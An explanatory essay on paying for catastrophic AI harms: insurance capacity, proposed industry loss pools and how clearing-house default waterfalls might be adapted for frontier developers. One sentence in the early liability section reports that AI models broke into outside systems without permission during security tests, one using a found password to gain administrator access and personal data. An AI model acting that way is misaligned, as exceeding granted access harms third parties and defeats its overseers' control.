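# Shared loss funds for catastrophic AI liability: the clearing-house model

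## Why large AI harms could go unpaid

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one of their models plays a part in a disaster, the people it hurts can sue, and a court can order the developer to pay. But they can collect only what the developer and its insurers are able to pay. Financial markets have a similar problem when a trading firm fails owing more than it has. Clearing houses address this by guaranteeing trades and keeping a fund that all their members pay into, in case one of them cannot pay. Whether AI developers could copy this arrangement depends first on how much of a very large loss would go unpaid without it.

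### Liability to outsiders

Insurers separate first-party losses, meaning damage to a company's own systems or business, from third-party liability, meaning what the company owes to others it has harmed. The third parties who matter most here have no contract with the developer. Unlike a customer, who can read the terms and switch supplier, a hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted attack can only claim afterwards. In most cases it must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, though for some activities the law imposes strict liability, where causing the harm is enough. There are already small examples of harm to third parties. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that four of Anthropic's models got into real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it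 had found to gain administrator access, and reached an individual's personal information.

A case that size doesn't need a new kind of fund. But the word "catastrophic" covers very different sums. In insurance it starts at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance by 37 people from insurers, universities and AI companies. People who write about AI policy usually have much larger events in mind, and the blueprint draws a second line at $50bn, between "normal" and "societal-scale" catastrophes. Its example of a normal catastrophe is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Its comparisons for societal-scale catastrophes are the attacks of September 11, 2001, at about $150bn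 in today's money, and COVID-19, at about $20 trillion. A fund that could comfortably pay for another CrowdStrike outage would cover only a tiny share of the losses from such a pandemic.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. A firm with $40bn that could cause $100bn of damage can lose at most $40bn, so it acts as if the damage were $40bn. The other $60bn falls on the victims. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, society's expected loss is $1bn, so a $0.7bn safeguard that prevents it is worth buying. But the firm's own expected loss is only $0.4bn, so the safeguard would cost the firm more than it saves.

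It is unclear how much this changes the behaviour of AI companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, found the effect less important than expected. Cristian Trout, who also led the blueprint, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI. The textbook model counts only the money a firm has today, leaving out future profits and whatever else the firm's founders care about. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run their companies differently if they had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash against a major accident, and thinks the race for market share matters more.

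That is a fair point about incentives, but the people who get hurt still go without the $60bn, whatever the founders were thinking.

### What insurers can absorb

Insurance is the usual remedy. A company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays claims against the company above a deductible, which the company pays itself, and up to a limit. Insurers pass on part of the risk by buying their own insurance from reinsurers. Because insurers' own money is at stake, they may also inspect a customer, charge it more or refuse to cover it. The drawback is moral hazard, which means that a company has less reason to prevent a loss if it will not bear all of it.

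Insurance works best with many customers whose accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1m claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100m, and in nearly every year the total will fall between $70m and $130m. If a single shared fault instead triggers every claim at once, with the same 1% chance, the average is still $100m a year. But the insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $10bn in the year the fault occurs. Saving that much would take a century of premiums at $100m a year.

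AI is closer to the second case. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model can affect thousands of policyholders at once. The developers themselves are even harder to insure. An insurer can spread its risk across the thousands of businesses that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one disaster could cost more than decades of premiums from all of them. The blueprint therefore mostly concerns businesses that use agents, and leaves the worst catastrophes to purpose-built institutions.

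Insurers also price from records of past losses, and for AI disasters there are none. The nearest precedent is insurance against cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI traces its slow start to a lack of data: most organisations had no duty to report ransomware or espionage, and they kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. EconoFact points out that the attacks also kept changing, which made the available data less useful. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the market took roughly 20 years to mature. But the length of task that AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, so last year's accident records would be a poor guide to the risks of current systems.

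Insurers may be able to cover large AI harms without a long history of claims. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers priced reactor accidents remarkably well by the 1970s on very little data, and AI insurers should rely on tests of the models where past claims are lacking. They think cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Some of them work for companies that would sell this cover, which is a reason for some caution, and their own evidence is mixed. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, on data they call noisy. But insurers can absorb a steady run of small claims more easily than a rare, enormous one, and the worst single cases grew more serious, from an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

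Insurance policies also have exclusions, which are clauses that remove certain types of loss from the cover. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are some of the main forms an AI catastrophe might take. If a foreign state used a model to bring down a power grid, the exclusions for war-like acts and infrastructure failure could both apply. Insurers also cap what they pay for any single error, however many people sue over it. Fifty lawsuits over one data breach would count as one claim, so under a policy with a $5m limit per claim, the insurer would pay at most $5m in total.

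Insurers are now starting to exclude AI too. Until recently, most policies did not mention it, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so silence is risky for the insurer. Wilkins reported in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* that three major insurers had asked for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in general liability policies, the basic cover for injury and property damage. Even the blueprint, which is meant to expand AI insurance, advises insurers to exclude for now the losses that start with a failure at a model provider, a category that includes frontier developers.

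### The ceiling on commercial cover

Even if insurers were willing to cover AI developers, Trout estimates that one company could buy at most about $20bn of coverage. Trout infers this upper bound from other industries. The largest single policies for damage and liability, written for airlines and nuclear operators, provide coverage in the low billions, and some companies hold several of them. No insurer has offered an AI developer $20bn of coverage based on this estimate.

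No insurer can risk much of its surplus, the money left over after everything it expects to owe, on one customer. American property and casualty insurers, who cover damage and liability but not lives, hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, but that money backs every house, car and factory they insure. Trout roughly estimates all that cover at $30–45 trillion, which means two to four cents of surplus for each dollar promised. If damage reached $100bn, a full $20bn of cover would leave four fifths of the loss with the developer or the victims.

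Insurance has fallen short at much smaller sums. Anthropic settled a copyright case with authors for $1.5bn, less than a tenth of the ceiling. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, noted that the company's insurance did not pay the whole amount. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, had reported that part would come from Anthropic's own funds. This is weak evidence about disasters, because a copyright settlement is a different sort of loss and the gap may reflect how much cover Anthropic chose to buy as much as how much insurers would sell.

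Anthropic later warned investors, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning should not be read as an estimate, since companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against shareholders' lawsuits, and Anthropic's ran to more than 90 pages. But it comes from a buyer of insurance and agrees with what people who sell insurance have written.

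### What developers could pay themselves

The developer owes whatever insurance does not cover. Trout asked which companies could survive a sudden bill of $20bn. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because their assets and yearly revenues run to hundreds of billions. It was doubtful that the start-ups could. Most of their value lay in code, know-how and staff, and staff in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. By one report, OpenAI had lost about $5bn in 2024. It probably did not have the cash, so its survival would have depended on whether investors stayed confident in it. Trout thought Anthropic, then worth about $60bn, was the most likely of the smaller companies to raise more money in an emergency.

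That picture is badly out of date for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131bn on hand before it sold any shares to the public, and a positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026. Its reported loss of $80.7bn for the same months came from an accounting rule that required it to revalue notes that convert into its shares, because the shares had risen in value. In November 2026 it held the largest initial public offering on record, worth about $81bn according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, because the prospectus also allowed them to sell their own shares. Even so, a $20bn judgment would no longer bankrupt Anthropic, though one of $100bn or more still could.

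The stock market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, but the company could not simply use that sum to pay damages. Its existing shares belong to investors, so it can turn market value into cash only by issuing new shares and finding buyers. At $1.75 trillion, raising $100bn would take new shares worth about 6% of the company. If a disaster had cut its value by four fifths, the same sum would take nearly 30%, and many investors would refuse to buy because their money would go to claimants rather than into the business. This is known as wrong-way risk, where the event that creates the claim also weakens those who must pay it. Share prices can also fall without a disaster. Anthropic's dropped below the offer price within a week of listing, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune in December 2026, before recovering.

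Cash on hand is more useful to victims, but others have claims on it too. Anthropic has committed to spend about $750bn on computing, by Mills' figure, or roughly $800bn by Mowshowitz's. That is around six times the cash it held before the share sale, although the payments do not all fall due together. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand for Anthropic's products, and missing certain obligations could count as a default on others and make debt due early. Sellers also lists uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

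In a bankruptcy, people with damages claims usually rank equally with ordinary suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral. If the firm in the earlier example, with $40bn and $100bn of damage to pay for, also owes suppliers $60bn, victims and suppliers each get 25 cents on the dollar. The victims receive $25bn, and three quarters of their loss goes unpaid.

Several writers have proposed versions of a shared loss fund, a pool of money that frontier developers would pay into before any disaster. The fund would compensate outsiders when one developer owes more than it can pay. The responsible developer's own money would be used first, then the pool, and then further payments from the other developers, up to a cap they had agreed beforehand. Competing companies would in effect guarantee part of each other's debts to the public.

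## Proposals to pool liability among AI developers

Proposals for shared funds have little in common beyond the basic idea. In one plan, developers would pay nothing until a competitor had run out of money, while another would have them jointly own an insurer and pay into it before anything went wrong. The proposals also differ on which losses to share, and some pools would stop paying well before a loss became catastrophic.

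### The earliest proposals

The first proposal came in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019), which suggested "AI guarantee schemes" that would copy parts of the guarantee schemes in the financial system. The best known of those is deposit insurance, which repays savers whose bank has failed.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi proposed a compensation scheme to address a gap in the law. Courts usually make people pay only for harm they could have foreseen, but a system that learns from data can do things that even its maker did not foresee. Someone hurt by a driverless car might then have no one to sue. The scheme would pay people in that position, as well as those whose case would be too expensive or complicated to bring. AI companies would fund at least part of it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi left the exact arrangement open because it would depend on what else governments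 wanted the scheme to do.

This would help victims who cannot win a lawsuit. A hospital that wins $1bn from a bankrupt developer has a different problem, because the developer has no money to pay it.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) took the nuclear industry as a model. He recommended that frontier developers be strictly liable when their models cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and that the law require them to insure against this liability. The liability would be capped at a set amount. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a company that had built a product on its model.

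*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government pay for damage above the limit and charge developers a fee based on their risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. Because developers have a reason to call their own models safe, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

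The fees would help pay for safety research rather than build up a reserve for victims. Research projects would compete for developers' donations, and the public top-up would favour projects with several backers. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1m from each of four developers would get $16m in total, while a project with a single $4m donor would get no top-up. Taxpayers would pay the victims regardless of what the research achieved, so the plan is closer to public insurance with an industry levy than to a pool.

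### Making competitors pay afterwards

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposed that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the law would require all the other frontier developers to pay the rest between them. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

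Each firm's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman would estimate with a formula based on factors such as the computing power a firm uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products. Suppose the responsible firm owes $100bn but has only $40bn, and four other firms have risk scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2. They would split the remaining $60bn in those proportions, paying about $21.4bn, $17.1bn, $12.9bn and $8.6bn. If the riskiest of the four had lowered its score to 4, it would have owed about $18.5bn.

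The aim is to charge safer firms less, but the inputs Friedman lists measure a firm's size better than how careful it is. A developer that tested its models twice as thoroughly would owe the same amount unless the formula also counted testing.

In the basic version, the other firms start paying only once the responsible firm has nothing left. Friedman thinks this is probably the best way to limit moral hazard, but is not sure it suits AI. The failing firm might be close to a safety breakthrough, and if it collapsed, its staff and technology could go to a less careful company or a foreign rival. Friedman therefore also considers having the others pay earlier, for example once a judgment exceeds a fixed sum or a certain percentage of the firm's money. A public authority could also decide case by case. Early payments could be loans that the responsible firm has to repay.

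The fund is meant to improve safety as well as compensate victims. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of the proposal, Friedman argues that firms would develop and share tools for keeping AI under control, because making a competitor safer would also reduce their own expected payments. They might also agree on common safety practices and outside audits. Friedman expects such agreements to survive a challenge under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, but suggests writing an exemption into the statute to be safe.

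The plan would work alongside ordinary insurance. If the responsible firm in the example had a $20bn policy on top of its $40bn, the other four would owe $40bn instead of $60bn. The plan depends on ordinary liability law, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely hold developers liable, there will rarely be a shortfall to share, and the firms will have little reason to watch each other.

Friedman's articles lack a shared fund's advance payments and its upper limit on what the other firms could owe. Without advance payments, victims would have to wait for a judgment, then for the responsible firm's money to run out, and then for the other firms to pay. In the example, the smallest firm would owe $8.6bn whether or not it had the money, and it is unclear who would cover any shortfall. Friedman suggests that firms could protect themselves by forming a mutual, as many large American law firms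 have done, but leaves that up to them.

### An insurer that the developers own

The chapter on catastrophes in Trout and colleagues' 2026 blueprint centres on a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Frontier developers would insure each other through this not-for-profit company, which would also coordinate safety practices and fund research that no member wants to pay for alone. The blueprint's model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of American nuclear operators. The comparison is loose because that mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, while an AI liability mutual would have to pay outsiders.

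The mutual would be one part of a coverage tower, a stack of layers in which each starts paying when the one below it runs out. Ordinary insurers would take the first layer. Investors could carry some of the loss through catastrophe bonds; AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* develops this idea. The government would cover losses too large for the private layers, and in return it could demand security measures or charge the developers premiums. It could also give insurers summary results that no private tester could produce, taken from classified tests of, for example, whether the models help people build biological weapons.

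The tower's proportions are only illustrative, and the blueprint gives no dollar amounts for each layer. The closest it comes is a description of the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, insurers cover roughly the first $500m, nuclear operators together cover about $13bn more, and the government comes next. The two private layers total less than the $20bn of cover that Trout thought a single AI company might be able to buy. AI developers could therefore copy the order of the layers but would need much larger sums.

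The blueprint also lists a version of Friedman's plan as an option, in which the rest of the industry would cover harms that would otherwise bankrupt the developer responsible. It argues that AI companies already share one kind of loss, because a disaster at any of them would damage the reputation of all. Combining this plan with the mutual would come fairly close to a clearing house, with money set aside beforehand and further payments from competitors afterwards. But the blueprint doesn't work out how the two would fit together, and it describes its treatment of catastrophes as preliminary. Apart from Trout, its 37 listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

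In September, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) again made the case for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, putting more weight on oversight than on compensation. They argue that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers write, without experts finding out what went wrong. A mutual would set standards for its members and have them review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. Members would take this seriously because their own money was at stake.

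Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist all have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Kvist is its chief executive, and Dattani co-founded it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the company as developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risks. A mutual would need the same things, so the company could gain customers if developers formed one. The idea may still be sound, but evidence for it should also come from people who don't sell insurance services.

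*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares six ways to organise the market, is more cautious about mutual pools. It considers them a plausible next step in sectors where the members face similar risks. But such a pool would cover small, routine losses itself and buy reinsurance for large ones, so it would not help much if reinsurers were unwilling to cover those. A government backstop could pay the most but has the worst political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

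### Pools for smaller losses

Other plans also exclude the worst disasters from the shared fund. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposed three tiers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme events. Stetler intends the scheme to serve partly as regulation. Developers would have to meet safety criteria to qualify, so the government would not need to license models by predicting which ones were dangerous.

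Under this proposal, victims of a very large disaster would rely mostly on taxpayers for compensation. Competing developers would share the cost of ordinary accidents, which private insurers are already best placed to handle, but would stop sharing at about the point where one developer could no longer pay alone.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that private insurers cover the ordinary harms that AI agents cause. A public or pooled layer would cover shocks that hit many customers at once, because a single shared fault can trigger every claim at the same time. The paper gives no further detail about this layer.

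*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for a pool, and also the smallest. The plan is based on protection and indemnity clubs, in which shipowners have insured each other against claims by outsiders since 1855. It would start with three pools, for finance, healthcare and human resources. Each pool would include both the companies that sell AI systems in its sector and the organisations that use them. Membership would be compulsory above a certain size, such as 10,000 AI-made employment decisions a year, because the riskiest companies would be the most eager to join a voluntary pool. Members would pay more if their systems affected more people, and less if they could show good safety practices. A pool could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed its problems.

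Victims would claim directly from the pool, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The pool would pay them and then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm. In Friedman's plan, the responsible firm pays first and its competitors pay last. Paying from the pool first, as Afroze proposes, should get money to victims sooner, but the responsible member may already be bankrupt when the pool tries to recover it.

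Afroze also suggests that each pool pay the first $50m of a loss, all the pools share the part between $50m and $500m, and reinsurers cover anything above that. A $700m loss would therefore cost the sector's own pool $50m, the pools together another $450m, and reinsurers $200m. If the loss were $100bn, the pools would pay only $500m, leaving reinsurers to cover $99.5bn, about five times as much as Trout thought one company could buy. The shipowners' clubs have a further layer, an agreement that raises their total capacity to roughly $9bn per claim, but Afroze's figures for AI include nothing similar.

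The choice of sectors is also a problem. These pools would suit harms such as a hiring system rejecting qualified people or a diagnostic tool injuring patients. A cyberattack on a power grid falls outside all three pools, and a frontier developer would not necessarily belong to any of them.

### Comparing the layers

No published proposal seems to base AI liability on clearing houses. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* draws instead on stock exchanges and FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The paper is about setting rules, such as requiring experts to try to break a model before its release, and its outline includes no fund for losses.

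A clearing-house version therefore has to combine several parts. The mutual provides a way to collect money before a loss. Friedman's plan resembles an assessment, which is a call for more money from the surviving members after a loss, although clearing houses usually cap their assessments. A clearing house also usually puts some of its operator's own capital at risk before using the innocent members' money. The table shows which of these layers each proposal has. "None mentioned" means that the outline of the plan omits the layer without necessarily rejecting it.

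| Proposal | Money paid beforehand | Assessments after a loss | Operator's stake | Cap on what members pay | Public backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Possible; industry funds all or part | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Possible, if industry funds only part |
| Friedman | None required; firms may form a mutual | Yes, in shares set by riskiness | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
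| Trout and colleagues | Yes, through the mutual | Optional, through shared residual liability | None mentioned | No figure; the government covers the excess | Yes |
| Stetler | Yes, insurance premiums; the pool's funding is unclear | None mentioned | None mentioned | No figure; the pool covers only non-catastrophic losses | Yes, federal reinsurance |
| Afroze | Yes, by scale of use and safety record | Pools share losses between $50m and $500m | None mentioned | $500m per loss across all pools | None mentioned; private reinsurance instead |

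None of the proposals in the table includes a separate stake from the operator. Friedman's plan has no operator unless the firms create one. In a mutual, the members own the insurer, so any capital it loses is already theirs. A separate stake would have to come from an owner other than the developers, or from managers who risk their own money.

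## How a clearing house shares a member's loss

A clearing house guarantees a trade by standing between the buyer and the seller. Suppose an oil producer agrees to sell a refinery one million barrels in six months' time at $70 a barrel. The clearing house replaces this contract with two, buying the oil from the producer at $70 and selling it to the refinery at $70. If the producer goes bankrupt, the refinery's price is still $70, because its contract is with the clearing house. Most clearing house members are banks and brokers, which also trade for clients, but this example treats the producer and the refinery as members.

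A clearing house normally neither gains nor loses when prices move, because its loss on a contract with one member cancels its gain on the opposite contract with another. The Bank of England paper *Central counterparty loss-allocation rules* (Elliott, 2013) calls this a matched book. The book stays matched only while both sides pay. When a member fails, the clearing house still owes money to the member on the other side, and it covers the loss from several pots of money in a fixed order, called the default waterfall.

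European law sets that order. Under Article 45 of *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called EMIR, a clearing house must first use the failed member's collateral, then that member's contribution to the members' shared default fund. It must then use some of its own money before using the other members' contributions. Britain kept this order after leaving the EU.

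The Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, from two committees of central banks and securities regulators (CPSS-IOSCO, 2012), set worldwide standards for clearing houses. Under Principle 4, the most important clearing houses must have enough money to survive the failure of the two members that would cost them most in extreme but plausible conditions, a rule known as Cover 2. Clearing houses must also have clear rules for handling a default and for sharing out any loss that their resources do not cover.

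### Daily payments and the defaulter's own money

The clearing house starts protecting its members before any of them fails. Every day, it works out what each contract is worth, collects money from members whose contracts have lost value and passes it to members whose contracts have gained. If the price of oil for delivery in six months rises from $70 to $72, the producer pays $2m, which goes to the refinery. These payments, called variation margin, stop losses from building up over the life of a contract. They can rise sharply in turbulent markets. The Bank of England told the Chancellor that variation margin requirements rose by 149% after the United States announced its new trade policy in April 2025, and that members were able to pay.

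Suppose the producer fails the next morning. The clearing house needs a new seller to balance the refinery's contract, and it usually looks for one by holding an auction among the surviving members. If the oil price has risen to $75 by then, a new seller will want $3m to take over a contract that the clearing house last settled at $72. The clearing house therefore loses $3m. Without the producer's earlier payment, it would have lost $5m.

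In November 2025, 38 clearing houses rehearsed the failure of a fictional member they all shared, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings from the 2025 CCP global international* (2026).

Initial margin is meant to cover the $3m. It is collateral that each member posts against its own contracts to cover losses between the member's final daily payment and the time the clearing house has dealt with the contracts. *Central Counterparty Risk* (Arnsdorf, 2011) puts this period at two to five days. The CPSS-IOSCO principles require initial margin to cover the estimated loss over that period with at least 99% confidence. Arnsdorf, who worked at JP Morgan, points out that members are more likely to fail when markets are in trouble, and that a large failure can itself move prices, so margin may fall short in more than one default in 100.

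For very large positions, collateral must grow faster than the position itself because larger positions take longer to sell, as Cont explains in *The end of the waterfall*. A position four times as large takes about four times as long to sell without disturbing the market. Price swings grow roughly with the square root of time, so they are twice as large over the longer period. With four times the position and twice the price swing, the possible cost is eight times as large.

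If the producer had posted $2.5m of initial margin, the clearing house would take the last $0.5m from the producer's contribution to the default fund. A member's initial margin can pay only for losses on its own contracts, while its contribution can also pay for losses that other members cause. Clearing houses usually recalculate initial margin every day and contributions about once a month (Bielecki, Cialenco and Feng, 2018, *A Dynamic Model of Central Counterparty Risk*).

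### The money of the operator and the other members

Once the failed member's money runs out, the operator's stake covers the next losses, which gives the clearing house's owners a reason to be careful. A clearing house earns fees on the volume of trades, and high margin requirements can drive trade away. Cont argues that without a stake, a profit-maximising clearing house has no reason to ask for more margin than the law requires.

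Under the EU rules that Cont describes, the stake is a quarter of the clearing house's capital. This is usually small next to the other layers, so Bastide, Crépey and colleagues (2022) left it out of their calculations in *Derivatives Risks as Costs in a One-Period Network Model*. The German clearing house Eurex has added a second stake, which it uses alongside the surviving members' contributions, according to its *Default Waterfall*.

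The clearing house next uses the surviving members' contributions, typically dividing the remaining loss in proportion to what each survivor has paid in. A member that contributed $10m of the survivors' $100m total would bear 10% of that loss. Its share grows if more members fail, because fewer are left to pay.

Arnsdorf compares membership to selling insurance against the failure of every other member. Members usually have to sell this insurance without seeing one another's trades or collateral. A member's risk can rise even if its own positions have not changed. After a loss, the surviving members must also refill the fund, either at once or within about 30 days.

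EMIR forbids a clearing house from using the surviving members' initial margin to cover another member's default, even though the clearing house already holds it and could easily draw on it for cash. Cont objects to using this margin because doing so would cost the most to members who had posted the most collateral, and would encourage firms to trade wherever margin requirements were lowest. The survivors would also have to replace the margin at once, or their own contracts would be unprotected.

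Once the default fund is empty, many clearing houses can demand further payments, called assessments, from the surviving members, though the limits vary widely. In 2013, Elliott found that one clearing house capped assessments on commodity contracts at 275% of a member's contribution to the fund. EuroCCP had no cap for members that stayed, but those that gave notice to leave by the end of the next business day owed at most twice their initial margin and contribution combined.

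Assessments are less reliable than money already in the fund. By the time a clearing house makes one, two large members have probably failed, and the same market shock may have weakened the others. This wrong-way risk would also affect AI developers after a disaster. Forcing a weak member to pay could push it into default too. Cont therefore recommends that clearing houses leave assessments out when testing whether they have enough money.

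### When the layers run out

Most companies would enter bankruptcy at this point. If a clearing house did, its members might wait a long time for their money, and nobody would be sure which contracts were still in force. Clearing houses therefore have recovery tools that let them reduce what they owe.

The main tool is to cut the winners' gains. In the oil example, the clearing house loses $3m because the refinery has gained $3m. If the waterfall could cover only $2m, the clearing house could pay the refinery $2m and keep the rest. Where there are many winners, the clearing house cuts each one's gains by the same percentage, and members on the losing side still pay in full. Elliott explains that this should almost always be enough, since every loss on the failed member's contracts is matched by gains on other members' contracts.

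Cutting gains can fall short when the clearing house has to pay for a replacement. If the new seller demanded $3.2m to take the producer's place, the clearing house would still be $0.2m short after keeping the refinery's whole gain. Cutting gains also does little about losses from other causes, such as a fall in the value of the fund's investments.

If nobody will take over the contracts at an acceptable price, the clearing house can cancel contracts on the other side. It settles them in cash at a recent price, which stops the loss from growing. The Australian clearing house ASX Clear (Futures) would do this only if it could neither auction the contracts nor transfer them privately, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Standard 12*. It would first cancel only some of the contracts, and would cancel all of them only as a last resort.

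Cancellation harms members who rely on their contracts. The refinery might receive its gains so far, but it would lose its fixed price and have to arrange a new one during a crisis. Cancelling only some contracts does less damage, but it can discourage bidding in the auction that comes before it because, as Elliott points out, members who can tell that their own contracts are safe have less reason to bid.

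The last step is resolution, in which a public authority takes control of the clearing house and tries to keep its services running without cost to taxpayers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the international body that coordinates financial authorities. Its *Guidance on Financial Resources to Support CCP Resolution* (2024) allows for an authority to step in before the clearing house has used every recovery tool, for example if further demands on members would endanger the rest of the financial system.

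FSB (2023) examined seven tools for this stage. Some bring in outside money, such as insurance, a separate resolution fund, or bonds that the authority can write down. Others take more from the clearing house's owners and members, for instance through extra cash calls or further cuts to gains. Under the FSB's April 2024 standard, authorities should have a combination of these tools but do not need all seven.

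### The same layers in an AI disaster

Suppose, using invented figures, that five frontier developers, A to E, set up a fund with the same layers. Each posts $5bn of collateral, which can pay only for harm that its own models cause. A to E also pay $6bn, $5bn, $4bn, $3bn and $2bn respectively into a default fund, $20bn in total. The operator adds a stake of $0.5bn. After a large loss, the operator can call on each surviving developer for up to twice what that developer paid into the default fund.

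One of A's models then causes $25bn of damage to outsiders. For simplicity, assume A has no insurance and no other money the victims can reach.

| Layer | Money available | Used | Damage still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's collateral | $5bn | $5bn | $20bn |
| A's contribution | $6bn | $6bn | $14bn |
| Operator's stake | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $13.5bn |
| Contributions of B, C, D and E | $14bn | $13.5bn | $0 |
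| Assessments on B, C, D and E | Up to $28bn | $0 | $0 |

The victims receive the full $25bn, and $0.5bn remains in the fund. If the other four developers split their part of the loss in proportion to their contributions, B loses about $4.8bn, C $3.9bn, D $2.9bn and E $1.9bn. Together they pay $13.5bn for a disaster they did not cause, more than the $11bn that A pays. If the damage were $11bn or less, A would pay for all of it.

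B, C, D and E also have $20bn of their own collateral with the fund, which cannot be used to pay A's victims. If C caused another disaster before anyone had refilled the fund, only C's $5bn of collateral and the last $0.5bn in the fund could pay for it, unless the operator made assessments. Restoring their contributions would cost the four developers another $13.5bn, at a time when their customers and investors might also be nervous about AI.

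### Which layers would work for AI

The financial structure is the easy part of the clearing-house model to copy because it doesn't depend on what caused the loss. Members set aside collateral and contributions beforehand, the operator sets aside a stake of its own, and a rule determines whose money is used first.

The CPSS-IOSCO principles require clearing houses to accept only low-risk collateral. An AI fund should likewise refuse shares in AI companies, because a disaster would probably lower their value. The law would also have to keep the collateral separate from the developer's other assets, so that victims would not have to share it with other creditors if the developer went bankrupt.

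Deciding how much collateral to ask for would be much harder for an AI fund. A clearing house can use years of daily prices to check how often its collateral would have fallen short, but an AI fund would have neither market prices nor past catastrophes to check against.

Clearing houses also use invented scenarios, and an AI fund could do the same. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) modelled an extreme global slowdown in which several members failed at once, and found that clearing houses had enough money. But in such a test, the clearing house already knows which contracts its members hold. An AI fund would have to guess both what a model might do and what the damage would cost. The $5bn in the example would therefore be a judgement, and the developers would argue about it. The fund could still work with a rough figure, especially if the operator or a regulator set it cautiously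 and raised it when a developer released a more capable model.

But no rule can reproduce daily settlement. The clearing house in the oil example lost $3m instead of $5m because the producer had already paid for the first part of the price rise. A developer might release a model with an undetected dangerous flaw and earn money from it for a year. There would be no loss to collect until the harm happened, and then the whole loss would arrive at once. If there were warning signs, such as a worrying test result or a near miss, the operator could demand more collateral. That would help, but the operator would be collecting against a guess about future losses, whereas daily settlement collects losses that have already occurred.

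A clearing house limits its loss by auctioning the failed member's contracts to others, who take them over. An AI fund could not do this, because nobody can take over a power cut or a patient's injury.

Requiring developers to agree, as a condition of membership, that the operator or a regulator may order them to withdraw a dangerous model might stop the damage from growing. This would work best for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. If the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) were already public or stolen, other people could go on using it. Withdrawal also would not help people who had already been harmed.

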